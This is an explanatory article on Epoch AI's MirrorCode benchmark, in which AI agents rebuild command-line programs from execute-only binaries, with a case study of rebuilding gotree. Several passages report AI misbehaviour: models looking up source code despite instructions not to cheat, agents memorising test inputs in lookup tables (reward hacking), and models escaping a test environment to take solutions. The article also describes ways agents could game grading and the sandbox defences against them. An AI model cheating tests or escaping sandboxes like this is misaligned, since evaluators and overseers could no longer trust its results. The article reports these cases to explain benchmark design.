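# MirrorCode: Epoch AI's benchmark for rebuilding whole programs without their source code

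## What MirrorCode measures and why it was built

MirrorCode is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) for AI systems that write software. Two research organisations built it: Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out complex work without help. In each task, the AI gets a program it can run but whose code it cannot read, and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The benchmark is meant to help find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own, which is the opening question of Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the project's main web page.

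MirrorCode has 25 target programs, which are the existing programs to be rebuilt. Some are small utilities like those that come with Unix. Others compress files, encrypt data, convert and search data in various formats, handle biological data, check code for faults, or run code in a particular programming language.

The Unix tool `dirname` is a small example of what the work involves. It takes the location of a file and prints the folder that the file sits in, so for `/home/anna/letter.txt` it prints `/home/anna`. Most programmers could write that in a few lines, but it is less obvious what the tool should print for a single slash or for no text at all. Someone rebuilding it without the code would look in the documentation and, if the answer wasn't clear there, run the original on those inputs. An AI working on MirrorCode does the same for programs that can have dozens of commands and many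 more unusual inputs to handle.

### The basic ideas

MirrorCode tests language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, including computer code, and then produce text. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their developers usually charge by the token. A language model on its own can only produce text, so it needs an agent scaffold to do a job on a computer. The scaffold is software that repeatedly runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and lets the model edit files, until the model submits its work. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

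A session lasting several days soon exceeds the model's context limit, the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Epoch AI handles this with compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so the model can continue. A token budget still limits each run by capping the total amount of text the model may process.

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Go or C. For many languages a compiler then turns that text into a binary, a file that a computer can run and a person can make very little of. Agents on MirrorCode have such a runnable copy of the target program, the reference binary. They can try it on any input they like and look at the output, and they also have the program's documentation and a set of example tests. They have neither the source code nor the internet. With the source in front of it, an agent could go through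 the original file by file and translate. Without it, as Epoch AI notes, the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, bet that only a fraction of talented programmers could rebuild a sophisticated program on these terms. (Jack Clark writes that newsletter and works at Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score in June.)

All the targets are command-line programs, where the user types a line of text and the program prints text back. This makes marking simple, because a computer can compare the new program's output with the original's, character by character. An agent solves a target only if every output matches, including on held-out tests that it never saw while working.

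Size is harder to measure. The usual measure, the number of lines of source code in the original, is rough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gives 16,000 lines for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees; 61,000 for Pkl, a configuration language from Apple; and 87,000 for qsv_select, which only picks out and reorders the columns of a table. Rebuilding qsv_select is unlikely to be more work than rebuilding a whole language, so its count probably includes shared code from the larger qsv toolkit, most of which the task never touches. Counts also differ between sources. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer at Epoch AI who develops MirrorCode, placed Pkl among programs of roughly a hundred thousand lines. A tenfold difference in lines probably does mean a bigger job, but the difference between 61,000 and 87,000 is weak evidence of one.

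### The gap it was meant to fill

Most coding benchmarks set much shorter tasks than MirrorCode does, such as fixing a bug or adding one feature to an existing program. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter issue that announced MirrorCode's full release, many of them cap the cost at around $1 to $10 per task, and their runs last minutes or at most hours.

A $10 budget, the top of the usual range, may be plenty for a bug fix, but it makes the measurement unreliable for a job that would take a person weeks. A model that runs out of money near the beginning gets the same score as one that can't do the job. Epoch AI therefore set its budgets to fit the size of the work. One run on one of the largest targets cost $2,600, 260 times the usual maximum, and the AI worked for 19 days without human intervention.

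The early results suggest that the worry about budgets was justified and applied to Epoch AI's own limits too. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reproduces the announcement of the preliminary results, in which Epoch AI reported that on the harder targets the models were still making progress when they hit their token limits. Such failures give only a lower bound on what the models can do.

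When a single attempt costs thousands of dollars, few outsiders can afford to repeat the whole test, and nobody can run each target hundreds of times to average out luck. MirrorCode tests each model at greater length, but on a small number of programs.

### One kind of task at every size

Adamczewski explained the design in a podcast that Epoch AI recorded before the release. The conversation began with the complaint that models master most benchmarks within months, and even the very good ones within a year or two. His answer was to look for a kind of task that can keep getting harder, ideally without limit, while the setup stays the same.

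He thought rebuilding programs fit. The simplest targets are utilities like `dirname`, or `ls`, which lists the files in a folder; the originals of the most trivial ones might run to ten or a hundred lines. Interpreters, which run code in a programming language, and type checkers, which look for a certain class of mistake in code, are more complex. As the most complex examples, he named compiler systems and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. (The kernel is not a command-line program, so it is better read as an indication of scale than as a likely target.) Across this range, the agent gets nearly the same instruction, which is to make a program that does the same thing as the one it is given.

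MirrorCode currently covers only the lower part of this range. The largest targets that Adamczewski described had about a hundred thousand lines, a hundredth the size of a ten-million-line program. The benchmark could be extended to larger programs, but someone would have to find them, prepare tests for them and pay for the runs.

Using existing programs also solves other problems. A huge project invented for a benchmark may turn out to be impossible, or its description may leave out something important. An existing program is known to be possible to write, and the agent can check the original wherever the documentation is vague. The original also supplies the answer key, because the correct answer for any input is whatever the original prints. Adamczewski sorts benchmarks by whether they are marked by an ordinary algorithm, another language model or a human, and MirrorCode belongs to the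 first group. Human marking is slow and expensive, and a language model's opinion of a hundred thousand lines of code would be hard to trust.

A reader who commented under the Epoch AI newsletter disputed the assumption behind all this, that larger programs are harder to rebuild. The reader thought the targets were mostly collections of standard, separate functions with little architecture connecting them. If so, rebuilding a large target would amount to many small jobs, each about the size that language models already handle well, and success would be weaker evidence of ability on large projects than one would expect from the line count.

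The objection has some merit for gotree, whose 16,000 lines serve more than 40 commands, or about 400 lines per command if one ignores shared code. It seems weaker for an interpreter or a type checker, where the parts depend on each other and a wrong decision about how to represent the language can cause problems throughout the program. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said in the podcast that some of the more complex targets need "architectural taste" to keep the program from falling apart, and that it remained to be seen whether the models had it. Even a long list of small jobs tests whether the agent can keep track of the list for days without breaking what it has already finished. But the objection does mean that judging how large a project an AI can manage requires looking at which programs it rebuilt, not just how many lines of code they contain.

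### Saturated before release

Adamczewski wanted MirrorCode to be very hard for AI. He tried to allow for progress when he set the difficulty, but still set it too low. He admitted on the podcast that many of the project's early tasks were already saturated, meaning that the leading models completed them so reliably that the results no longer distinguished one good model from another.

With budgets of several hundred million to a billion tokens, the best systems of the time could rebuild nearly everything except the very hardest targets. The hardest one they had definitely completed was a converter for CommonMark, a precise definition of the Markdown text format. It turns Markdown into the HTML of web pages, and the original has about 16,000 lines of C. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it without AI help, but he called this extremely speculative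 because Epoch AI had no data on how long people take. He also thought the models would more likely than not complete the hundred-thousand-line programs if they had more tokens.

He attributes the models' success to the kind of task he chose. The agent can find out exactly what the program must print for any given input, so it can track its progress, and it can keep working for many times the length of its context. Having exact outputs to check against makes MirrorCode easy to grade, but it also makes the tasks easier, and much ordinary software work has no such check.

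Burnham didn't think it mattered very much if part of a benchmark was too easy at release. A benchmark on which models immediately score 100% is a little disappointing, he said, but it still replaces a vague feeling about AI progress with a definite fact. Adamczewski cared less about how long the benchmark would last than about describing what AI can do with exactly specified software at each order of magnitude.

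They are right if the question is how large a project AI can complete, because a target that every model rebuilds still shows a size that AI has reached. But such a target is useless for comparing models. *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, The Decoder's news report on the June release, says that every model in the test reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid and parseqsv. Epoch AI sorts its targets into Small, Medium and Large buckets, and its leaderboard now leaves out the Small ones. The benchmark could still measure progress on harder targets in June, when no run had fully solved 8 of the 25 targets, according to the benchmark's paper as quoted by Clark.

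### Authors, funding and dates

MirrorCode is by Tom Adamczewski, David Owen and David Rein. Epoch AI credits Florian Brand, Giles Edkins, Allen Hart and Daniel O'Connell with contributing target programs, and Rasmus Faber-Espensen with important work on the infrastructure. The project was small by industry standards. Adamczewski said in the podcast that he was more or less the only person on it with a lot of engineering experience, and that it would have gone much faster with three engineers. He relied on language models for most of the technical work and tentatively guessed that they doubled his speed. They were worse at choosing programs to rebuild, although he found the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 better than those of earlier models.

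METR "funded and co-developed" MirrorCode, according to *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), METR's short notice of the preliminary results, and Epoch AI acknowledges a grant from METR. METR's support for the results is therefore not an independent check on them. The benchmark is also close to METR's other work. METR has proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and the podcast's host introduced MirrorCode as something like a second set of tasks for that purpose.

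The preliminary results came out on 10 April 2026, under a title about evidence of AI doing "some weeks-long coding tasks". According to the passages Clark quotes, the full benchmark was then expected to have more than 20 target programs. Epoch AI announced the full release on 26 June, with 25 targets. It made the agent scaffold and 22 of the targets public, with each target in versions for six programming languages, for a total of 132 tasks. The other three targets stay private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

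By early August Epoch AI had a leaderboard with new settings. Models must rebuild each of the 15 Medium and Large targets in two programming languages, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. In the June paper, most targets had a budget of 1 billion tokens and no time limit, and Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

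## How a task is run and graded

One of MirrorCode's small targets is `cal`, a Unix program that prints calendars. Typing `cal 2 2024` prints February 2024 with the days arranged in weeks. A student could write a basic version as an exercise, but the standard Linux version does much more. Its manual page, *cal(1)*, lists 17 options, including ones that start the week on Monday, number the days from 1 to 366, add week numbers or print several months at once. MirrorCode may use a different version, so the details of `cal` below only illustrate what an agent has to deal with.

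Even the plain calendar is harder to reproduce than it looks. By default, `cal` follows Britain's change from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar in September 1752, which dropped 11 days, so that month jumps from the 2nd to the 14th. For earlier dates it uses the Julian calendar, where every fourth year is a leap year, so February 1700 has 29 days while February 1900 has 28. A programmer working from general knowledge could easily miss this, and the result would look right for any year people normally ask about.

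### What the agent gets and what it lacks

The agent gets the reference binary, the documentation, the sample tests and a programming language in which to write the new program. The sample tests are commands the finished program must handle. Epoch AI includes them to clarify the scope of the job, which matters for a large program because the benchmark may cover only some of its features.

The binary is execute-only, which means that the agent can run it but can't open the file and look at its contents. Otherwise the agent could use a decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into something resembling source code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, a similar benchmark from Meta, give this as the reason for the same restriction in their own tasks. There is no limit on how often the agent can run the program, as Adamczewski explained in the podcast, Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks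 doomed?*

All of this happens inside a Docker container, a closed-off environment on a computer, with no internet connection. The agent therefore can't download the source code of `cal`, which is publicly available. It also can't install third-party packages, which are ready-made code that programmers share. This second restriction matters more for some other targets, such as a program that converts Markdown to HTML. A programmer would usually install a package that does nearly the whole job, and if the agent did the same, we would learn very little about whether it could build a converter.

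Models look up the answer when they can. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, but a panel of language-model judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks, so blocking internet access is much more reliable than detecting cheating afterwards.

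### One run from start to finish

The model has four tools. It can run shell commands, read and change files with a text editor, run the visible tests with `evaluate_testcases`, and hand in its work with `submit`. Epoch AI based the scaffold on a simple agent from Inspect, a library for testing AI from the UK's AI Security Institute.

A run continues until the model calls `submit`. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the scaffold by default sends a message asking it to continue, or to submit if it has finished, according to the library's documentation, UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*. Models sometimes generate text saying they will use a tool and then don't call it, so without this message, a run that had already lasted days could end by accident.

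Compaction shortens the session record that the model sees, while the scaffold keeps the full version. The model may therefore no longer have the exact result of an experiment it ran the day before. It can repeat the experiment, because the binary is still available, or read its notes if it saved any to a file.

For `cal`, a sensible agent would begin with the manual and the sample tests, then run the binary to fill the gaps. The manual refers to the smallest year `cal` can use but doesn't give the number. It gives the months as 1 to 12, but not the message that appears for month 13. It also doesn't specify how many spaces go between the columns or whether lines end with spaces. The agent can find each of these details by running a command or two.

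Next, the agent writes a first version and calls `evaluate_testcases`. Suppose 40 tests fail, nearly all for years before 1752. The agent could run `cal 2 1700` on both programs, see that the original prints 29 days and its own prints 28, and work out that the leap-year rule is different for those earlier years. It would then correct the rule, run the tests again and work on the remaining failures. Calling `evaluate_testcases` doesn't end the session, so the agent can do so after every change.

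After all the visible tests pass, the agent can also keep working by making up thousands of new commands, running each one on both programs and looking for differences. This is probably the best preparation for the held-out tests, and it is possible only because the agent has the binary. But the agent does not have to do this, and if it submits as soon as the visible tests pass, it may miss a mistake that it could easily have found.

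The work ends when the model submits or reaches its token budget (or, on the August leaderboard, its seven-day limit). Epoch AI's system then runs the full set of tests, including those the model has never seen.

### Where the tests come from

Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI derived some from the original programs' test suites and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models.

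These sources of tests complement each other. A program's developers often add a test after something has gone wrong, so their test suite contains cases that an outsider wouldn't think of. Real data contain odd combinations that occur in practice. A language model can quickly write more tests for features that would otherwise have few. However, many of the developers' tests are public, so the model being tested may have seen them in training, along with the program's code.

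All the tests are end-to-end tests. One for `cal` might consist of the command `cal -m 9 1752`, which asks for September 1752 with weeks starting on Monday, and the exact text that the original prints. Unit tests, which check a single function inside a program, would be useless here because the new program needn't contain the same functions. An end-to-end test works regardless of how the agent organised its code or which language it used.

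Such a test requires the original program to print the same output every time for the same command. `cal` with no arguments prints the current month, so an answer recorded in March would be wrong in April. Whoever prepares the tests has to leave out commands like this or give the program the same date every time.

To pass, the new program must match the original on both standard output (stdout), where command-line programs normally print results, and standard error (stderr), where they normally print error messages. The two look the same on a screen, but when a user saves the results to a file or passes them to another program, the error messages usually still appear on the screen. If a new version of `cal` sent its error message about month 13 to stdout, the message would end up in the file instead.

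The text in each channel must match exactly, so a single missing space fails the test. Other programs often read this kind of output, and an extra space or a different order can break them. With this rule, Epoch AI also doesn't have to decide which differences matter for each of 25 programs.

A rebuilt program can fail a test because of an invisible difference in its output. For example, `cal 25 11 2020` highlights the 25th of November when it prints to a terminal, but not when the output goes elsewhere. Programs highlight text by printing special codes around it, so a new `cal` that always printed the codes would fail a test in which the original printed none, even though both calendars had the same dates in the same places.

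Because output must match exactly, the new program has to reproduce any bug in the original that a test triggers, or it fails that test. This is reasonable if the aim is to replace a program without disturbing anything that depends on it. The tests don't measure whether the code is clear or well organised, so a program that nobody could maintain would still count as a solve if it printed the right text.

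### Why some tests stay hidden

Epoch AI hides some of the tests from the agent, 34% of them on average, so that it can't pass by storing the answers. If the agent could see every test, it could run each test command on the original, save the output, and write a program that looks up the command and prints the saved text instead of building a calendar.

The table below has six imaginary tests for `cal`, two of them held out. For simplicity, it gives only the number of days in the month, though the real `cal` prints the whole month. It compares a lookup table with two programs that calculate the calendar: one applies the modern leap-year rule to every year, and the other switches rules in 1752, as the original does.

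| Command | Test | Days in the original's output | Lookup table | Modern rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cal 2 2023` | visible | 28 | pass | pass | pass |
| `cal 2 2024` | visible | 29 | pass | pass | pass |
| `cal 9 2025` | visible | 30 | pass | pass | pass |
| `cal 1 2026` | visible | 31 | pass | pass | pass |
| `cal 2 1900` | held-out | 28 | fail | pass | pass |
| `cal 2 1700` | held-out | 29 | fail | fail | pass |

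All three programs pass the four visible tests. The lookup table fails both held-out tests because it has no entry for either command. The program with only the modern rule fails one of them because its author never tried an early date. Held-out tests therefore catch honest mistakes as well as cheating. They also allow the agent to get plenty of feedback on the visible tests without seeing every test used for grading.

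Agents do write lookup tables. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For one task, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Most agents in that study came close to full marks on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest drop grew with program size, from 21 points when the original had fewer than 10,000 lines to 100 points when it had more than 25,000. In the 100-point case, a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones.

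Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which means pursuing the score instead of the goal it is supposed to measure. That seems too broad, because an agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to make them work together would show the same drop. Either way, their results are a good reason not to trust visible tests on large projects.

MirrorCode's held-out tests are probably less surprising to an agent than those in *SpecBench*, because Epoch AI holds back part of the same collection of tests instead of writing a second set designed to be more demanding. A MirrorCode agent can also use the original program to check any combination of features. The agents in *SpecBench* had only a written description, some starter code and the visible tests.

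A complete lookup table is easy to defeat, but an agent could also write a mostly genuine program and add special cases for the few visible tests it can't get right. This is less likely to work the more tests the underlying fault affects. If the held-out tests are a random 34% of the total, a fault that affects only one test has a 66% chance of affecting a visible one, in which case the special case hides it. If a fault affects five tests, the chance that all five are visible is 0.66 to the fifth power, or about 13%. For ten tests, it is less than 2%. Special cases could therefore occasionally let a program with one obscure fault pass, but they are unlikely to hide a feature that doesn't work.

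### Other ways to cheat

A wrapper, a short program that passes every command to the original `cal` and prints the output, would pass even the held-out tests. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code for scoring to a separate sandbox (another closed-off environment) that doesn't contain the reference binary. The agent can't easily include the binary with its own code either, because copying a file normally requires permission to read it.

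An agent might also try to interfere with the grading instead of working on the program, for example by changing the expected answers or the software that counts the passes. The final scoring therefore takes place outside the sandbox where the agent worked. The system logs what the new program prints and checks whether it exactly matches the original's output, so a program that printed a message saying it had passed would fail.

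Epoch AI tested these defences by telling agents to cheat to get a high score. No agent succeeded with the current scaffold. This is better evidence that the defences work than the absence of cheating in ordinary runs, where an agent may never have tried.

Epoch AI's trial is still evidence only about the agents that took part, and later models may be better at finding weaknesses in the sandbox. In July 2026, Clark described an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took the solutions from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking work, so they weren't typical of the models most people use. But the incident suggests that Epoch AI would need to repeat its trial as models improve.

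### The 100% rule

The solve rate is the share of runs that pass every test, averaged over the target programs, so a run that passes 99.9% of the tests counts as a failure. A model that solved one target in all three runs and another in one of three would have a solve rate of 67% on the two.

Requiring a program to pass every test is very strict when there are many tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each test independently has a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance of passing all *n* tests is then 0.999 to the power of *n*. A program with 1,000 tests passes all of them about 37% of the time, and one with 2,000 tests about 14%, though both pass 99.9% of their tests on average. For an even chance of passing all 2,000, each test's probability of failure would have to be about one in 2,900.

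The agent can improve these odds by fixing the test failures it can see. If it fixed all of them and the held-out tests kept the same 0.1% failure rate, only the held-out tests could prevent a solve. With 34% of the tests held out, that would be 340 of 1,000 tests or 680 of 2,000, and the chance of a solve would rise to about 71% or 51%, respectively.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though, because different tests use the same parts of a program, so their failures cluster. Almost every test for `cal` depends on the code that works out which weekday a month begins on. If that code is wrong, hundreds of tests fail together, and one correction fixes them all. The mistake about leap years before 1752 would affect a smaller group. Another 50 tests for February 1700 with different options would hardly make the task harder for an agent that had already got the leap-year rule right.

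Clustering can raise the solve rate a lot even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose one in every 20 attempts at a program has a bug that breaks 20 of its 1,000 tests, and the other 19 attempts pass every test. Each attempt still fails one test on average, as in the first illustration, but 95% of attempts are solves instead of 37%.

The number of tests isn't a very good guide to how hard a target is. The number of separate mistakes an agent could make, and whether the tests would reveal them, matter more. Zhao and colleagues argue that as a program grows, the connections between its parts multiply much faster than its features. If they are right, a large program offers many more opportunities for mistakes than its number of features would suggest.

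Clusters can also be very small. According to a note on Epoch AI's main MirrorCode page, the best attempts at rebuilding gotree, the toolkit for evolutionary trees, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual use of a command for handling dates. Under the 100% rule, these attempts count the same as a program that doesn't run at all, although Epoch AI calls them near-perfect.

Of the eight targets that no run had fully solved in June, four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, according to passages Clark quotes from the benchmark's paper. Lowering the passing threshold from 100% to 99% would raise the number of targets with at least one successful run from 17 to 21.

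But a 99% threshold would allow a version of gotree to fail 20 tests, which could include every test for a rarely used command. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own benchmark. They treat the share of tests passed as useful only for comparing models, because even one failed test can mean that a solution has a fundamental flaw.

The average share of tests passed would be a worse headline score than the 100% rule, which requires a program to pass every test. The Decoder reports that failed runs on MirrorCode typically pass 90% or more of the tests, so most averages would be close together near the top of the scale, and a model could score high without ever completing a program. A program that meets the 100% rule could replace the original on everything the tests cover. However, the rule doesn't distinguish a failure caused by one wrong date from one caused by a missing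 feature, so the share of tests passed is still useful for seeing what a model can nearly do.

### What is public

Epoch AI has released the scaffold and 132 tasks, which pair each of 22 target programs with six implementation languages. The languages include Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much rarer and which the August leaderboard uses as its second language. Only the language of the agent's copy changes between versions of a task, so a model that can't work out one difficult feature of a target is likely to fail on it in several languages.

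Outsiders can use the release to test other models, try a different scaffold or check whether a failed test was fair. Checking the tests is useful because one bad test can prevent every model from solving a target. However, the published tasks may end up in the training data of future models. The original programs were already public, but developers could now deliberately train on the tasks built around them.

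The three private targets offer a partial check on this. One is in the Medium bucket and one is in the Large bucket, and both count towards the leaderboard. The third must be in the Small bucket. A model trained on the public tasks should do noticeably better on them than on private programs of similar difficulty. But only two of the leaderboard's 15 programs are private, so it would be hard to tell such an advantage from luck or from a difference in difficulty between the private programs and the rest.

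## The gotree case: weeks of estimated human work in 14 hours

Gotree, Epoch AI's main example of a large program that AI can rebuild, works with phylogenetic trees, which are family trees for species, genes or virus samples. Each tip is something biologists have data on, and each point where branches meet is a common ancestor.

Frédéric Lemoine and Olivier Gascuel developed gotree at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to automate the tedious parts of studying evolution. *Gotree/Goalign* (Lemoine and Gascuel, 2021) gives the example of building a tree of 25 primate species and comparing it with a reference tree, which takes 19 steps. Other programs handle the few steps that need heavy computation, such as working out the tree from the animals' proteins. Most of the rest are chores like converting files, renaming species and removing unwanted ones. Researchers tracking Covid-19 and Ebola have used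 the toolkit, which also includes a companion program for genetic sequences.

### What the agent had to reproduce

Gotree usually reads a tree as a line of text in a format called Newick. The project's introduction page, *Gotree*, has this small example:

```
(1,(2,(3,4,5,6)polytomy)internal)root;
```

Each pair of brackets encloses a group, and the label after the closing bracket is the name of the group's common ancestor. Tips 3, 4, 5 and 6 all descend from the ancestor named `polytomy`, the biological term for a point that splits into more than two branches. In a real tree, the tips would have proper names, often followed by the branch length.

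If the user passes this line to `gotree draw text --with-node-labels -w 50`, gotree prints a drawing. An older copy of the page, *Gotree* (2020), shows the output with its spacing intact:

```
+--------------- 1
|
root            +---------------- 2
|               |
+---------------|internal        +--------------- 3
                |                |
                |                |--------------- 4
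                +----------------|polytomy
                                 |--------------- 5
                                 |
                                 +--------------- 6
```

Matching this tree character for character is fiddlier than drawing a similar one. Some of the horizontal branches have 15 hyphens and others 16, apparently because the width set by `-w 50` doesn't divide evenly into three levels. An agent has to work out how gotree rounds and notice that it adds spaces to the end of each line to make all the lines the same length.

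Besides drawing trees, gotree has commands that calculate statistics, move the root of a tree, remove tips, compare two trees or estimate how well the data support each branch. Lemoine and Gascuel count more than 60 commands, while Epoch AI counts more than 40. They may just be counting differently, since `brlen clear` and `brlen round` could be two commands or two uses of `brlen`, which changes branch lengths.

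MirrorCode may also leave out some of gotree's commands. Those that download trees or upload them to a website can't work without the internet. Commands that generate random trees are hard to test because their output changes every time unless the user sets a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Even with a seed, an agent writing in another language would have to reproduce gotree's random number generator. MirrorCode also doesn't require agents to rebuild the code library that Lemoine and Gascuel provide for other programmers, so "rebuilding gotree" means rebuilding only the parts of the command-line program that the tests cover.

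### Solved, except for one test

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of roughly 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours for $251. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt it, according to the April report as quoted by Clark. According to Clark's quotations from the June paper, both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400.

Epoch AI says on its main page that Opus 4.7 "solved" gotree, but even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, the one on date annotations (dates attached to parts of a tree). A program counts as solved only if it passes every test, so gotree, the benchmark's best-known success, does not add to any model's solve rate. It must be one of the four targets whose best run in June scored above 99% but below 100%.

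Epoch AI is using "solved" in a looser sense here, and explains in a note on the page that these versions cover essentially everything within the task's scope. That seems fair as a description of what the models can do. A program that fails one test in 2,001 has clearly not missed a major feature, and calling it a failure would be odd when the question is how large a project AI can handle. Still, using "solved" in two senses on one page is confusing, and the qualification is easy to miss. The Decoder's news report repeated the 14 hours and the $251, but not the failed test.

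The best versions stopped at the same score and failed the same test, which suggests a particular obstacle rather than random carelessness. The agents may never have tried the case if the test was held out. If it was visible, they knew about the failure and either couldn't fix it or gave up.

Most biologists would probably never encounter the fault. But Lemoine and Gascuel designed gotree's commands to be chained, with each command's output going straight into the next. If the rebuilt command printed a wrong date without an error message, the mistake could spread through the rest of an analysis before anyone noticed. A crash would be less harmful, because the user would know something had gone wrong.

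### How good is the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks?

Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI assistance would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, or about 6 to 49 times the 14 hours Opus 4.7 took. In calendar time, the engineer would take 24 to 204 times as long, because people sleep and take weekends off.

The table works out what each end of the range would mean for one engineer working five days a week.

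| | 2 weeks | 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 80 | 680 |
| Multiple of the agent's 14 hours | about 6 | about 49 |
| Lines of the original per working day | 1,600 | about 190 |
| Commands per working day, if there are 40 | 4 | about 1 every 2 days |
| Hourly pay at which the work would cost $251 | $3.14 | $0.37 |

The lower end looks optimistic because few people could write 1,600 lines a day for two weeks while also finding out how an unfamiliar program behaves. But a rebuilt gotree could be much shorter than the original, especially if the tests leave out some commands. The upper end allows two days per command, which seems generous for simple commands but not for those that need an unfamiliar statistical method.

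These checks are rough, and the estimate itself doesn't seem much firmer. In April, the passage Clark quotes introduced the range with "We guess". By June, the main page gave the same range with "We believe" and no explanation of how Epoch AI arrived at it. Adamczewski had already admitted on Epoch AI's podcast that such times were guesses without data behind them.

His own guess for the CommonMark converter, several weeks, is similar to the one for gotree, and the two originals are almost exactly the same length, but the work is quite different. CommonMark is a detailed set of rules for a single conversion, and the rules affect one another, for example when a quotation contains a list that contains code. Gotree has dozens of commands, many of them simple. An engineer could easily need twice as long to write the same number of lines for one as for the other.

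The estimate also depends on the engineer's background. Someone who had worked with phylogenetic trees would recognise most of what gotree does, while an equally good programmer who hadn't might spend days learning what the output means. Outside the benchmark, an engineer could also use existing tools, such as the Python and R libraries Lemoine and Gascuel list, which already read and edit trees. The MirrorCode task forbids this, so the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks probably exaggerates how much time an AI would save someone who just needed a working replacement.

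Estimates for the other programs are no more exact. Epoch AI's main page estimates months of human work for the most complex programs, while its newsletter says "weeks to months" for the hardest ones. Clark, writing about sophisticated programs in general, thought that people able to rebuild one would probably spend "many days" on it.

To measure this properly, someone would have to time several engineers rebuilding gotree under the same rules as the agent. At an illustrative $50 an hour, each attempt would cost $4,000 to $34,000 if Epoch AI's range is right, which may be why nobody seems to have done it. It would still be worth doing for even one or two targets, because the claim in the April report's title that AI can do some "weeks-long coding tasks" depends on Epoch AI's guess about how long people would take. If good engineers needed only four or five days to rebuild gotree, it would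 not be a weeks-long task.

### The cost compared with human labour

The conclusion that AI is cheaper depends much less on the guess about how long a person would take. Opus 4.7's run cost about $18 an hour, which is not especially low, but the run was short enough that the total was only $251. An engineer paid $50 an hour would have to finish in about five hours to match that, or in eight hours to match the most expensive runs, which cost around $400. Even if Epoch AI's lower estimate of 80 hours were five times too high, the engineer would cost $800, twice as much as those runs.

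This comparison covers only the price of one successful attempt. Someone paying for the work would also pay for failed attempts, and might not know which ones had failed without a good set of tests. Epoch AI had already prepared 2,001 tests and the documentation, and running the original program would give the correct output for any other input. A company that wanted an AI to write a new program would have to do some of that preparation itself, which might cost more than the run.

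Newer models aren't always cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. But for gotree, even tripling the cost of a few hundred dollars would still leave it well below an engineer's pay.

### Is gotree one program or forty small ones?

Gotree is a good test of one reader's objection to MirrorCode. The reader commented under Epoch AI's newsletter that most of the benchmark's targets are collections of separate functions, and that the models' training data contain many examples of such functions.

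Gotree's developers, Lemoine and Gascuel, describe it in a way that supports the objection. They say the toolkit has "one atomic command per task", following the Unix tradition of small tools that users combine. The command `gotree brlen clear` removes the branch lengths from a tree, and `gotree support clear` removes the scores for how well the data support each branch. The two commands work independently, so an agent could write both in a few lines and get one wrong without affecting the other.

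But it can write them in a few lines only if it already has code that reads, stores and prints the tree. Nearly every gotree command needs this shared code. According to *Gotree*, the program accepts four file formats, and the commands have to get the same tree from any of them. A mistake in reading Newick could cause failures in `draw`, `labels`, `stats` and dozens of other commands.

Biologists distinguish between rooted trees, which have a starting point for the oldest ancestor, and unrooted trees, which show only how the groups connect. On the introduction page, `gotree stats` reports 198 nodes (tips and branching points) and 197 branches for a random unrooted tree with 100 tips. For two random trees of that size, `gotree compare trees` finds 97 branches only in the first, 97 only in the second and none in common. The comparison leaves out the 100 branches that lead to tips, so 97 of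 each tree's 197 branches remain.

A rooted tree with 100 tips has 199 nodes and 198 branches if every split is in two. An agent that gave every tree a root would count one node and one branch too many for unrooted trees in `stats`, and could go wrong in `compare trees` for the same reason. It could correct each command separately, but would have to remember to do so for every later command that counts branches.

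Moving the root can expose a less obvious mistake. In the tree `((A,B)90,C,D);`, 90 is the support score for the branch that separates A and B from C and D. If the user moves the root to the branch leading to A, the tree becomes `(A,(B,(C,D)90));`. The 90 now comes after C and D because it belongs to the branch between the two pairs, and that branch now leads to C and D.

Suppose the agent had instead stored the 90 with the common ancestor of A and B, since that is where it appears in the original text. The program would print the tree correctly until the root moved. It would then print `(A,(B,(C,D))90);`, which attaches the score to the wrong branch. Gotree avoids this by storing names with nodes, and lengths and support scores with branches. An agent that stored support scores with nodes might discover the problem only after writing 30 commands that relied on that choice.

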